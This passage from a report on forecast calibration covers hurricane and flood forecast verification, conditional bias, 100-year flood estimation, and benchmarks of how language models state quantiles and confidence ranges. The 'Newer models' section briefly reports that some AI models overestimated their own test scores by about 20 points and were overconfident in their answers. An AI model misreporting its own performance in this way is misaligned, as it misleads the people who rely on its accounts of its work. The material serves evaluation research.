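| European Centre's physics-based model | 65.2 | 174.5 | 24.3 | 35.3 |
| GFS, the main US global model | 78.9 | 362.3 | 20.2 | 32.2 |
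| HWRF, a US hurricane model | 79.5 | 311.1 | 18.8 | 25.9 |

DeepMind's track errors were 16% smaller than the official forecast's at two days, but slightly larger at five. Its wind errors were close to the official ones at every lead time. In the eastern North Pacific, DeepMind's model had by far the best track forecasts at longer lead times, with five-day errors 22% below the official ones. But a physics-based hurricane model predicted wind speed better there, with an average five-day error of 12.0 knots, compared with 16.7 for DeepMind's.

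A model that predicts one quantity well on average may not predict another well. The European Centre's model was nearly as good as DeepMind's at predicting tracks five days ahead, but its wind forecasts were barely better than those of the simple statistical model.

The NHC plans to publish each season's full verification in the following spring, so 2025 is the latest season with final figures.

### Did the best models on average do best on extremes?

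The clearest test is rapid intensification, an increase in maximum winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 episodes in 2025, and they accounted for about 10% of all forecasts, an unusually high share. The NHC measures success with the critical success index, the number of correct forecasts of rapid intensification divided by the number of times it occurred or was forecast. A miss and a false alarm therefore lower the score equally.

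*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025), a preliminary analysis of the season, found that the official forecasts scored higher than every model at forecasting the most dangerous changes. DeepMind and HWRF scored about the same, although HWRF's average wind error at two days was about 50% larger than DeepMind's. The model with the best average errors was therefore not the best at forecasting the most dangerous changes.

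Averaging the ensemble members may explain part of this result. Suppose half of them show a storm strengthening by 40 knots on the second day and the other half show the same increase on the third. Their average rises by only 20 knots on each day, so it never shows rapid intensification, even though every member does. The forecasters faced this kind of uncertainty with Melissa. The members agreed that it would become very strong but disagreed about the timing. The average is a good single forecast if the aim is a small typical error, but counting the members that show rapid intensification is a better way to estimate its chance.

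The official forecasts also had the highest score for 2023–25, but both comparisons included only storms that intensified rapidly at some point. This excluded false alarms for all other storms, which favours forecasters who readily predict rapid intensification. The scores are still evidence of skill, because false alarms lowered them when an included storm was not intensifying rapidly.

The results for Melissa were similar. DeepMind's track forecasts were about as good as the official ones or slightly better, and far better than those of the GFS, whose five-day errors averaged 500 miles. But Reinhart reports that the official wind forecasts beat every model up to four days ahead. Melissa was also a hard test for an AI model because few hurricanes in its training data could have been as strong. All 50 ensemble members predicted a major hurricane five days ahead, so the model could at least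 predict a very severe storm, but this doesn't show that its probabilities for record-breaking storms are accurate. The verification report scored only the average of the 50 members and did not check whether their spread was calibrated.

### Why hurricane forecasters are better calibrated

NHC forecasters choose a central track and wind speed, and for most of their distributions a computer adds a spread based on measured past errors. This is probably the most important difference from laboratory experiments, where participants have to judge the spread themselves. The finance chiefs in the survey by Ben-David and colleagues could have used past stock-market returns in much the same way. An organisation with a long record of its own errors can avoid overprecision without training anyone to imagine extremes better.

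This method works only if future errors resemble past ones. It can't anticipate an unusually difficult season, and five years contain few storms like Melissa. Ensembles help with the first problem, because disagreement between forecasts is a sign that a particular storm is hard to predict. The wind-probability model uses this information for tracks, but the version DeMaria and colleagues tested did not use it for wind speed.

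Frequent feedback probably helps too. NHC forecasters issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, and each season they receive a detailed analysis of their errors. Their two-day genesis outlooks are well calibrated, which suggests that people can learn to state sound probabilities under these conditions. Their seven-day outlooks are less well calibrated. Forecasters have had less practice with these, because the NHC only extended the outlook from five days to seven in 2023. But development is also harder to predict a week ahead, and the two explanations can't be separated using the records.

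## Flood forecasts checked against outcomes

Hurricane forecasters have only a few seasons of relevant errors to learn from, whereas many rivers have gauges with decades of daily measurements. Hydrologists use these records for two tasks. Forecast centres predict a river's flow over the next few days or weeks, and they can check thousands of predictions against the measured flow. Engineers who design bridges and levees need to know the 100-year flood, the flow that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any year. They often have to estimate it from a few decades of annual peaks, which may not include a flood that large.

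### How an ensemble river forecast works

The US National Weather Service runs the Hydrologic Ensemble Forecast Service (HEFS), which covers about 3,000 river locations. Brown (2013), in *Verification of temperature, precipitation and streamflow forecasts from the NWS Hydrologic Ensemble Forecast Service*, describes its design, which has three steps:

1. A statistical program takes a weather model's rainfall and temperature forecasts and corrects them using the model's past errors. It then generates about 50 possible versions of the coming weather.
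2. A river model keeps track of the water stored in soil and snow, and converts each version of the weather into a series of river flows.
3. Another statistical program adjusts these flows, using past differences between the river model's output and measured flows. It also widens the ensemble to allow for errors in the river model.

As in the hurricane wind simulation, the forecast probability of a high flow is the share of ensemble members that reach it.

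These corrections need a long record of errors from the same weather model, but weather services keep upgrading their models, so they rerun the new model on past dates to produce "reforecasts". Brown (2015), in *An evaluation of the minimum requirements for meteorological reforecasts from the Global Ensemble Forecast System*, used 26 years of reforecasts and stressed that nobody can validate HEFS on extreme events without an adequate archive.

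The Weather Service developed the third step but did not put it into operation, according to *Improving Operational Ensemble Streamflow Forecasting with Conditional Bias-Penalized Post-Processing of Precipitation Forecast* (2025). In *Improving Inflow Forecasts*, Haynes (2022) lists the lack of any allowance for river-model error as a critical gap and adds that routine verification of the operational forecasts is not readily available. Most of the published evidence therefore comes from reruns of past forecasts, which may be better than the forecasts users received.

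### Ordinary flows and high flows

Brown tested all three steps on eight river basins, two in each of four regions, with forecasts up to 14 days ahead for 1979 to 1999. The final correction made the stated probabilities more reliable at low and moderate flows, but in three of the four regions it improved them little at the highest flows, which the forecasts tended to underestimate.

The problem was worst in the mid-Atlantic region, at a reservoir that supplies New York City. The ensemble average was about 15% too low across all wet-season flows, but about 60% too low on the days with the highest 10% of flows. When Brown averaged flows over 12 days instead of one, the shortfall for the highest flows fell to about 40%, partly because errors in the timing of each storm matter less over a longer period.

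Most of the error at high flows came from the rainfall forecasts. In many basins the forecasts often missed the heaviest rain, and a statistical correction can't add a storm that the weather model didn't predict. In *The application of sub-seasonal to seasonal (S2S) predictions for hydropower forecasting* (2021), a correction widened an overly narrow ensemble and made the probabilities reliable overall, but it could not fix the forecasts for the summer of 2011, when the weather ensemble failed to predict high inflows.

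High flows were much easier to predict where they had a slower cause. On the Dolores River in Colorado, they come mainly from melting snow that has built up over months, and the forecasts were hardly more biased at high flows than at ordinary ones. In northern California, where the weather model predicted large winter storms relatively well, the forecast probabilities were reliable over a wide range of flows about a day ahead. The quality of forecasts in a river's upper tail therefore depends partly on what causes its floods, not only on how rare they are.

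### Why good forecasts underpredict the largest floods

Hydrologists call an error that changes with the size of the flow a conditional bias. Even calibrated forecasts look too low when judged only on the largest floods, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Underestimates of those floods are therefore not enough to show poor tail calibration.

Suppose rainfall forecasts and actual rainfall, after rescaling, are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.7. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.7 times the forecast. When this prediction is 2, actual rainfall averages 2, so the prediction is unbiased for anyone acting on it. But when actual rainfall is 2, the prediction averages only 0.98.

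*Improving Operational Ensemble Streamflow Forecasting* describes a way to reduce these underestimates. The method adds a penalty for bias at each level of the outcome, with a weight *α*. If *ρ* is the correlation, the forecast is then multiplied by

(1 + *α*)*ρ* / (1 + *αρ*²).

With no penalty, this is the least-squares answer, *ρ*. As the weight grows, it approaches 1/*ρ*. The table shows the effect in the example.

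| Weight on the penalty | Multiplier | Average prediction when the outcome is 2 | Average outcome when the prediction is 2 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.49 | 0.57 |
| Very large | 1.43 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

With the full penalty, forecasts are unbiased on days when heavy rain falls, but forecasts of heavy rain are about twice as high as they should be. Their average squared error is slightly larger than that of always predicting 0. *Improving Hydrologic Forecasting Using Ensemble Conditional Bias-Penalized Kalman Filter* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two conditional biases, one associated with false detections of an event and the other with failures to detect one. Calibration can reduce false detections but not failures to detect.

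The mid-Atlantic shortfall of 60% is weak evidence of miscalibration, because Brown selected those days by their outcomes. Brown also attributes some of the missed peaks at the reservoir to an ensemble that was too narrow, which would be a real calibration error. He could check this by grouping the forecasts by stated probability, as he did for the Californian forecasts, which were reliable.

### What happens when forecasters correct for it

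*Improving Operational Ensemble Streamflow Forecasting* tested a moderate version of the penalty at 46 locations, using reruns of forecasts for 2000 to 2019. The penalty generally improved the CRPS on high-flow days, with larger gains for larger flows, but made it slightly worse over all days.

The gain at high flows is hard to interpret because, as the paper warns, a score restricted to high observed flows is not proper and forecasters can game it. But the loss over all days doesn't prove that the original upper tail was sound either, because the ordinary CRPS detects tail errors poorly. A threshold-weighted score over all days would have been more informative.

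The team also tried data assimilation, which uses the latest measured flow to update the river model's estimate of how wet the ground is. Together, the penalty and data assimilation improved the CRPS for flows over the next three days by more than 20% in nine of eleven regions. Nearly all of the overall gain came from data assimilation, which did slightly better without the penalty. The penalty helped only at longer lead times, starting at about four days for flows above the 90th percentile, two days above the 95th and one day above the 99th. Knowing a river's current state therefore helps for less time when the flow is extreme, because large floods depend mostly on rain that has not yet fallen.

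These results probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because the team tuned the river models on data that included the test period and simulated snowmelt using measured rather than forecast temperatures.

A flood manager who wants to miss fewer floods can keep the calibrated ensemble and issue warnings at a lower probability, for example whenever the chance of flooding exceeds 10%. This is simpler than inflating the forecast. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, but the stated probabilities stay correct for a reservoir operator who weighs missed floods and false alarms differently.

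### Detecting rare high flows

Kim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Skill of Medium-Range Ensemble Precipitation and Streamflow Forecasts*, tested how well forecasts separated days of high flow from other days in five flashy basins in north Texas. The forecasts were best at identifying flows above the 75th percentile, and became worse as the threshold moved up or down. For flows above the 99th percentile, using weather forecasts for up to 15 days instead of three raised the share detected five to eight days ahead by about 10% or more.

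The comparison allowed false alarms on 5% of the days without a high flow. Flow exceeds the 99th percentile on only one day in 100, so at that rate a forecaster would raise about five false alarms for every day of high flow, even if she detected every high flow.

More severe events were also harder to predict in checks of live forecasts. In *Validation of NWS Hydrologic Ensemble Forecast Service Real-time Products at the Middle Atlantic River Forecast Center* (2020), the National Weather Service reports that HEFS and another ensemble system both predicted the "caution" stage of a river more accurately than minor flooding. During floods in small basins, the average of the HEFS ensemble was also much less accurate than a conventional single forecast for the first three days. But averaging smooths out peaks, as it did in the hurricane ensembles, so this result is weak evidence about the ensemble's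 upper quantiles.

Forecasts of high flows seem to be improving. *Assessing a Decade of Progress* (2026) analyzed HEFS forecasts issued from 2014 to 2025 at more than 90 locations in the western United States. Its preliminary results showed better performance at high flows, although the size of the gain depended on the measure and the lead time.

Upgrading a flood model can improve forecasts on one river and worsen them on another. The Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) is a European-run service that forecasts rivers worldwide. *A decision-led evaluation approach for flood forecasting system developments* compared two of its versions using retrospective forecasts for Bangladesh from 1999 to 2018. The newer version detected more low and medium floods on the Ganges, but the older one was better on the Brahmaputra, especially for flows above the 90th and 95th percentiles.

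### AI river models

AI models learn the relationship between weather and river flow directly from data. In 2024, Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* that their model predicted floods with a five-year return period at least as accurately as GloFAS, the existing system, predicted one-year floods. This was a large advance, but it does not show that the model predicted rare floods as well as common ones.

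*AIFL* (2026) describes a global AI model that predicts a single flow for each day. Its results show how much the measured accuracy for rare floods depends on the definition of a flood. When the test defined a flood by each river's measured history, 58% of the predicted 1.5-year floods were false alarms, meaning that they did not happen. All of the predicted floods with return periods of 50 years or more were false alarms, though this figure may rest on few predictions because such floods are so rare.

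The model looks much more precise when its predictions are compared with flood levels calculated from its own past flows instead of measured ones. Suppose a river's measured 10-year flood is 1,000 cubic metres per second, but the model's flows are always 30% too high, so its own 10-year flood is 1,300. A prediction of 1,200 is a false alarm against the measured level, but triggers no alarm against the model's. *AIFL* acknowledges that this partly explains the high precision, but defends the approach for issuing warnings. The approach is reasonable for users who only need to know that a flow will be unusually high for the river, but it is not enough for someone who needs to know whether the water will overtop a levee.

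The model's 10-year and 20-year flood levels averaged about 90% of the measured ones and were not too high on most rivers. The false alarms at high thresholds therefore probably came from a minority of rivers where the model's levels were much too high. Averaging across rivers hid these errors, just as pooling across topics can hide errors on individual topics.

A model that predicts a single flow for each day gives no quantiles whose calibration can be checked. *HydroDiffusion* (2025) describes an AI model that generates an ensemble, and its tests include whether the probabilities are reliable for the highest 10% of flows. A river reaches that level on about 36 days a year, so good calibration there would not show that the model is well calibrated for damaging floods.

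Return-period thresholds are uncertain, which affects both physical and AI models. *Using ensemble reforecasts to generate flood thresholds for improved global flood forecasting* found that different samples of annual peaks could give extremely different thresholds for the same river, which greatly affected measured forecast skill. An inaccurate estimate of the 20-year threshold may therefore make a system seem worse at predicting 20-year floods than it is.

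### Estimating the 100-year flood

The US Geological Survey estimates levels for events such as the 100-year flood from the annual peak flows at a gauge, as its *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2019), usually called Bulletin 17C, sets out the official US method. It fits a distribution to the logarithms of the peaks, using their mean, standard deviation and skew. A few decades of data give only a rough estimate of skew, so analysts combine the gauge's value with a regional one.

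The USGS edition of the guidelines lists several improvements on the previous version, Bulletin 17B. Analysts can now include imprecise evidence, such as a historical flood whose size is known only within a range. The confidence intervals are also more realistic because they account for uncertainty about the skew.

The table shows how uncertain the results can be, using estimates for a gauge on the North Fork Maquoketa River in Iowa. The estimates are in cubic feet per second, use data up to 2012, and come from USGS's *Summary of U.S. Geological Survey Reports Documenting Flood Profiles of Streams in Iowa*.

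| Flood | Chance in any year | Estimated flow | Confidence interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 10% | 15,300 | 12,600 to 18,700 | 1.5 |
| 50-year | 2% | 24,900 | 19,400 to 32,100 | 1.7 |
| 100-year | 1% | 28,800 | 21,600 to 38,300 | 1.8 |
| 500-year | 0.2% | 38,300 | 26,300 to 55,700 | 2.1 |

In June 2002 the river reached 22,600 cubic feet per second. Using data up to 2003, analysts rated this a 110-year flood, so their estimate of the 100-year flood must have been slightly lower. In July 2010 the river reached 25,000. Using data up to 2012, analysts estimated the 100-year flood at 28,800, at least 27% higher than before, and re-rated the 2002 flood as a 32-year flood. But 22,600 is still inside the new confidence interval for the 100-year flood, so the original rating may turn out to be about right.

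Other years of data, and possibly changes in method, also contributed to the revision. To isolate the effect of one flood, suppose a river has a record of 30 annual peaks with a median of 8,000 and a log standard deviation of 0.5. A log-normal distribution fitted to these peaks gives a 100-year flood of about 25,600. If the next year brings a peak of 30,000, that estimate rises by 16%, to about 29,700, and a flood of 25,600 becomes a 50-year flood. The estimated median rises by only about 4%.

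### Why estimated 100-year floods are too low on average

Even a careful analyst who knows the right type of distribution will, on average, see her estimated 100-year flood levels exceeded in more than 1% of years. Some of her estimates will be too high and others too low, but the errors don't cancel out. If the true annual chance of exceeding her level is 0.3% at one gauge and 3% at another, the average is 1.65%. The chance can't fall below zero, so it can be further above 1% than below it.

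The next table gives the average chance that a new annual peak will exceed the estimated level, if peaks are log-normal and the analyst estimates the mean and standard deviation of their logarithms from the record.

| Years of record | Median (50% if calibrated) | 20-year flood (5%) | 100-year flood (1%) | 1,000-year flood (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7.6% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 50% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
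| 100 | 50% | 5.2% | 1.1% | 0.14% |

The estimated median is perfectly calibrated on average, however short the record, because errors in either direction cancel. But with 30 years of data, rivers exceed the estimated 100-year flood about 1.5 times as often as the estimate implies, and the estimated 1,000-year flood 2.5 times as often. This excess comes from treating the estimated distribution as the true one, so it occurs even when forecasters have no psychological bias.

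The remedy is to widen the forecast distribution to include uncertainty about its parameters, just as the storm forecaster had to include her uncertainty about the median. For a log-normal river with 30 years of data, this means raising the usual multiplier from 2.33 standard deviations to about 2.50. An appendix to Bulletin 17B describes this kind of adjustment under the name "expected probability". The correction works only if the assumed type of distribution is right. The shape parameter in extreme-value theory, or the skew in the US method, adds further uncertainty that this table does not include.

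### Checking 100-year floods against later records

A 30-year record has a 74% chance of containing no flood above the true 100-year level, so one gauge's record is too short to tell whether its estimate is good. One solution is to count exceedances at many gauges. By the formula for planning a tail test, distinguishing a yearly exceedance rate of 1.5% from 1% takes about 3,500 independent observations. In ten years, 350 gauges would provide that many if their floods were unrelated.

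Flood records at different gauges are usually related, because one storm can flood many rivers. After Hurricane Florence in 2018, scientists examined 84 gauges in the Carolinas with at least ten years of data. According to ENR's *Flood Gauges Track Hurricane Florence's Historic Trendline*, the storm set records at 28 of them, and most of those broke records set by Hurricane Matthew two years earlier. If each gauge had a 30-year record and flood risk was not changing, a typical year would bring records at about three of the 84. But because one storm caused all 28 records, they are closer to a single piece of evidence than to 28. Scientists also chose these gauges because of the storm, so the count is weak evidence about whether estimated flood levels across the United States are too low. A fair count would include every gauge in every year, including those with no record floods.

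Too many exceedances, even in a fair count, could mean that the original estimates were poor or that the rivers had changed. USGS's *What is a 1,000-year flood?* notes that wet and dry cycles and changes in land use play a significant role in rising flood estimates. The State of Oregon's *Surface Water Information Modeling System* (2026) describes the assumption that past flows represent future ones as contested, and warns that natural climate cycles can look like trends in short records. Dropping older data to account for a real change shortens the record, which makes the estimated 100-year flood less reliable.

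Daily streamflow forecasts can be checked against far more outcomes than estimates of the 100-year flood can. The 20 years of reruns in *Improving Operational Ensemble Streamflow Forecasting* included an average of 54 forecasts per location for which the river then exceeded its 99th percentile, compared with an expected 0.2 floods above the 100-year level. Many of those 54 forecasts were for the same few storms, but they are enough to reveal and correct a large error in the forecasts' upper tail. The calibration of 100-year flood estimates depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution and on a realistic allowance for the uncertainty left by a short record.

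## Tests of quantiles stated by language models

Flood and hurricane services calculate most of their quantiles from records of past errors. A language model asked for a 95th percentile usually writes down a number without calculating it from such records, much as a person in a laboratory experiment would. Researchers have tested these numbers the same way they test people's, by measuring how often the stated ranges contain the true value.

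Most tests of language models neither score the medians nor count the misses above and below the range separately, and a test has to do both to compare upper quantiles with medians.

### How often stated ranges contain the truth

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a benchmark built from Science Olympiad questions that call for rough estimates. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10^13). The models answered with ranges whose lower and upper limits were whole powers of ten. On 500 test questions, their 99% confidence ranges contained the right power of ten only about 65% of the time.

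Ranges from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, contained the true value 63% of the time at a stated 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the model's ranges may not have depended on the requested level at all. They missed the true value 3.7 times as often as they should have at 90%, and 36 times as often at 99%. Rounding to whole powers of ten should have made the task easier, because a calibrated range rounded this way contains the true value at least as often as stated.

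The paper's description of the experiment lists Grok-3-mini, but its table of scores has Grok 4 Fast instead. The other two main models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small and cheap even by the standards of October 2025, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to current models.

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested 11 larger and newer models on 1,000 questions they generated from news articles. The questions were about figures such as the 2025 shortfall in the global silver supply, with outcomes between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 news articles before answering. No model's 90% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest with 61.5%. If errors were normally distributed around the middle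 of each range, Gemini's ranges would have needed to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times.

Some of the questions may have been easier than real forecasts. One of the paper's example questions was how many deaths from an Air India crash officials would confirm by October 2025. The crash happened in June, and the toll of 260 was public within weeks. A model that finds such a figure can give a narrow range and still be right, which raises its coverage without showing that it can judge uncertainty. Coverage was therefore probably lower than the published figures on questions whose answers were not yet public.

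Most models had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale. However, they grouped the questions by outcome, which tends to put underestimates among the large values and overestimates among the small ones, as in the forecaster's dilemma. The quantities differ so much in size that the grouping probably explains only part of the decline. Grouping the questions by the models' stated medians instead would show how much.

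Like people, the models gave wider ranges on questions where their estimates were further from the truth, so the width of a range was some indication of how far off the estimate was.

### Medians and the direction of misses

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed on 20.9% of questions, so the share of outcomes above its 95th percentile could have been anything from zero to 20.9%. Qin and Andriushchenko also asked for a median, but they measured the models' errors from the midpoint of the range and did not report how often outcomes exceeded the median. A midpoint is a poor substitute for a median if the quantity is skewed. The storm forecaster's 90% range runs from 1.9 to 52, so its midpoint is about 27, although her median is 10. FermiEval has no medians, and Epstein and colleagues did not separate high misses from low ones.

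Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, give some evidence on the direction of models' errors. They asked six models to estimate 178 statistics from data on US salaries, company finance and health, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models gave each answer as a full probability distribution, usually normal or log-normal. In all three datasets, more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of every model's distributions, so the models tended to overestimate. On company finance, too many true values also fell in the highest quarter, so the distributions were too narrow at both ends.

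Quarters are too coarse to test a 95th percentile. The distributions were too narrow for finance and health but too wide for salaries, so widening them all by the same factor would have made the salary estimates worse.

The most direct comparison of medians and upper quantiles is in *Is Capability a Liability?* by Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026). They asked 29 models for five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, of quantities that tend to grow quickly and then sometimes collapse. In one set of questions, models read a report on the state of a simulated game of Freeciv, in which computer players build rival empires, and forecast figures such as an empire's treasury or population. Another set used weekly measles cases from 1,339 outbreaks in US states between 1928 and 1962. The models saw the numbers for the first 12 weeks of each outbreak without being told what they represented.

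The table gives average results across models for the longest game forecasts and for measles 16 weeks ahead. The last column shows how many outcomes would have exceeded the 90th percentile if the models' distributions had been normal, with the right width but centered too low.

| Forecast | Outcomes above the median (50% if calibrated) | Outcomes above the 90th percentile (10% if calibrated) | Expected above the 90th percentile if only the centre was wrong |
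|---|---|---|---|
| Freeciv | 56% | 39% | 13% |
| Measles | 90% | 79% | 50% |

In both cases, the 90th percentiles were worse calibrated than the medians, in both percentage points and ratios. In the games, the medians were nearly right, but outcomes exceeded the 90th percentile almost four times as often as they should have. Errors in the medians explain very little of this, so the upper half of the distribution must have been much too narrow. Some outcomes that exactly equalled a stated quantile may count as exceedances, which could matter for small whole numbers such as a count of cities. For measles, the models underestimated both the typical growth of an outbreak and the uncertainty around it.

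All the measles series began while cases were rising, so a model that assigns a low probability to continued growth will be too low at every quantile. But on the statistics used by Renda and colleagues, the models were usually too high. The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that language models understate upper quantiles.

### Better calibration with worse scores

Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models, as measured by a general index of benchmarks, had better-calibrated 90th percentiles but worse pinball losses on those percentiles. In the games, capability had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the share of outcomes below the 90th percentile and a correlation of −0.57 with accuracy as measured by pinball loss. For measles, the correlations were 0.54 and −0.44.

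Both can be true because an exceedance rate ignores the size of errors. Suppose the outcome is 100 on each of ten occasions. A model that always states a 90th percentile of 80 is badly calibrated, but its average pinball loss is only 18. Another model states 80 once, 110 eight times and 10,000 once. One outcome in ten exceeds its 90th percentile, as it should, but its average loss is about 102, nearly all of it from the forecast of 10,000.

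More capable models were better at recognising exponential growth and continued it further, so their upper quantiles were more often high enough but occasionally far too high. Merrill and colleagues attribute the poor scores to ordinary cases in which the outcome stayed near the median. That explanation doesn't fit the measles results well, because on average only 21% of outcomes fell below the stated 90th percentile. The poor scores seem more likely to come from a minority of huge overestimates. On the same 16-week measles forecasts, some models had average scores of about 400 cases, while several others averaged above 100,000.

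Such errors also occur in medians. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, its reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation. Its forecasts still followed the trend, and its medians were about seven million times too high.

The decline in scores did not appear when quantities grew linearly before falling, and more capable models made better forecasts. They also did better on the exponential series when Merrill and colleagues scored only the probability of passing one fixed threshold, because forecasts of a thousand and ten million count the same if the threshold is 500. A benchmark of yes-or-no questions would therefore miss the decline.

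### Models trained to forecast quantiles

AI forecasts can have well-calibrated upper quantiles. Some models learn to produce quantiles directly by minimising pinball loss on large collections of numerical data. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), the share of outcomes below these models' 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles was within 2 percentage points of the correct figure. Another kind of model in the comparison, which combines decision trees, had almost perfectly calibrated medians, but its 80% ranges contained only 73% to 74% of outcomes.

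A model with good quantiles can still be wrong at levels it wasn't trained on. *t0* (2026) describes a forecasting model that produces five quantiles, which its software uses to estimate any level a user requests. The model's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained 79.8% of outcomes, almost exactly the right share. But 10.7% of outcomes exceeded its 99th percentile, when only 1% should have, so that estimate was effectively little more than the 90th percentile.

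### Whether the instructions change the result

Like people, GPT-4o-mini barely responded to the requested confidence level, but the newer models in *QuantSightBench* did adjust their ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. All three gave wider ranges at higher levels, but the ranges always contained the true value less often than the stated level, and the shortfall grew as the level rose.

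Specifying a confidence level in the prompt also improved the ranges. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the outcome 68% of the time when the prompt specified no level and 75% when it specified 90%. For Claude Opus 4.6, coverage rose from 67% to 74%. The interval score, calculated on logarithms so that large quantities would not dominate, improved by about a third for both models, which means the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width.

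More reasoning before answering had mixed effects. The next table shows the coverage of 90% ranges when the models received background information but could not search.

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

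Only Opus 4.5 improved by much more than chance could explain, and its interval score also improved. GPT-5.1 was the best calibrated of the four but did not improve with high effort.

Renda and colleagues came closest to testing the elicitation claim on language models. They asked o4-mini and GPT-4o to give distributions by stating the parameters directly, by giving five quantiles from the 5th to the 95th percentile, or by giving a mean and standard deviation. The format made no consequential difference to accuracy or calibration, so asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles was no better than asking for a mean and standard deviation. The experiment used only 178 statistics and two models that are now old, so it could have missed a small effect.

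Models can also state the probability that a given range contains the answer, instead of producing the range themselves. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, told 11 models a person's sex and current age. Each model guessed the age at which the person would die and stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables supplied the correct probabilities. The five reasoning models stated an average probability of 53.5%, while the correct average was 54.2%. The other six models stated an average of 66.5%, while the correct average was 52.8%.

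The average is nearly perfect because errors in opposite directions cancel out. When the range was only a year either side of the guess, the 11 models stated 34% on average, but the correct figure was about 10%. They were underconfident on the easiest questions. Judging a range may be easier for models than producing one, as it is for people, but the study can't show this because the models were not asked to produce ranges.

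A researcher could also use the life tables to test the accuracy claim directly, which is rarely possible with real quantities. The tables give the correct median and 95th percentile of age at death for any starting age, so the researcher could ask models for both and compare the errors.

### Numeric questions in bot tournaments

Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting programs, or bots, compete on questions about future events. Its spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions, and 31% of them asked for a number, such as the average US petrol price in April. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions separately. On the 21 of these with continuous numeric answers, a team of ten leading bots beat the professionals by an average of 3.47 points per question. In the second quarter of 2025, a similar bot team trailed professionals by 23.2 points on 21 numeric questions.

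This is a large improvement, but 21 questions are too few to show that the bots had overtaken the professionals on numeric questions. Across all 99 questions, the professionals were ahead by 1.25 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The scores are logarithmic, so they also can't show which part of the distribution improved. A team can raise its score by placing its median more accurately, narrowing a distribution that was too wide, or widening one that was too narrow. The published analysis does not report how often outcomes exceeded the bots' medians or upper quantiles, although Metaculus collects full distributions and could calculate this.

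Two features of the tournament improve the measured calibration of the bots' tails. The team forecast averages the members' distributions, so disagreement between bots widens it, as it did for Cooke's experts. The platform also rejects any numeric forecast that puts almost no probability inside the range the question allows, so the very worst forecasts don't count. Single answers from one model are likely to be less well calibrated.

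### Newer models

The models in these quantile tests are at least several months older than the newest ones. Researchers have tested some later models on other kinds of confidence, and the results vary by developer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers to factual questions but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. When the evidence was buried in other material, its most confident answers were right 89% of the time, while its stated confidence in them averaged 93.5%.

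Point estimates can also be too high or too low. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs and then predicted their own test scores, overestimating them by an average of 20 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. These tests didn't cover quantiles, but they suggest that a new model's errors may differ in direction from its predecessor's, so a developer can't assume that a correction for one version will work for the next.

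### A theory of narrow ranges

Epstein and colleagues offer a theory, which they call the perception tunnel, of why the stated level made so little difference on FermiEval. It assumes that a model has a sound distribution for the answer but in each reply uses only a random slice of it, as if the slice were the whole distribution. Every slice contains the same share of the probability, *b*, and is equally likely to start at any point that leaves room for it.

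Suppose *b* is 0.65 and a slice runs from the 20th to the 85th percentile. When asked for a 90% range, the model leaves out 5% of the slice at each end, so its limits are at the 23.25th percentile of the full distribution (20 + 0.05 × 65) and the 81.75th (20 + 0.95 × 65). The range contains 58.5% of the probability, which is 0.65 times the stated level. This is true wherever the slice starts, so the theory predicts coverage of 58.5% at a stated 90%, about 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Coverage cannot exceed *b* at any stated level.

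GPT-4o-mini's figures of 63%, 59% and 64% are close to these, but they are weak evidence for the theory because a model that gave the same range at every level would fit them at least as well.

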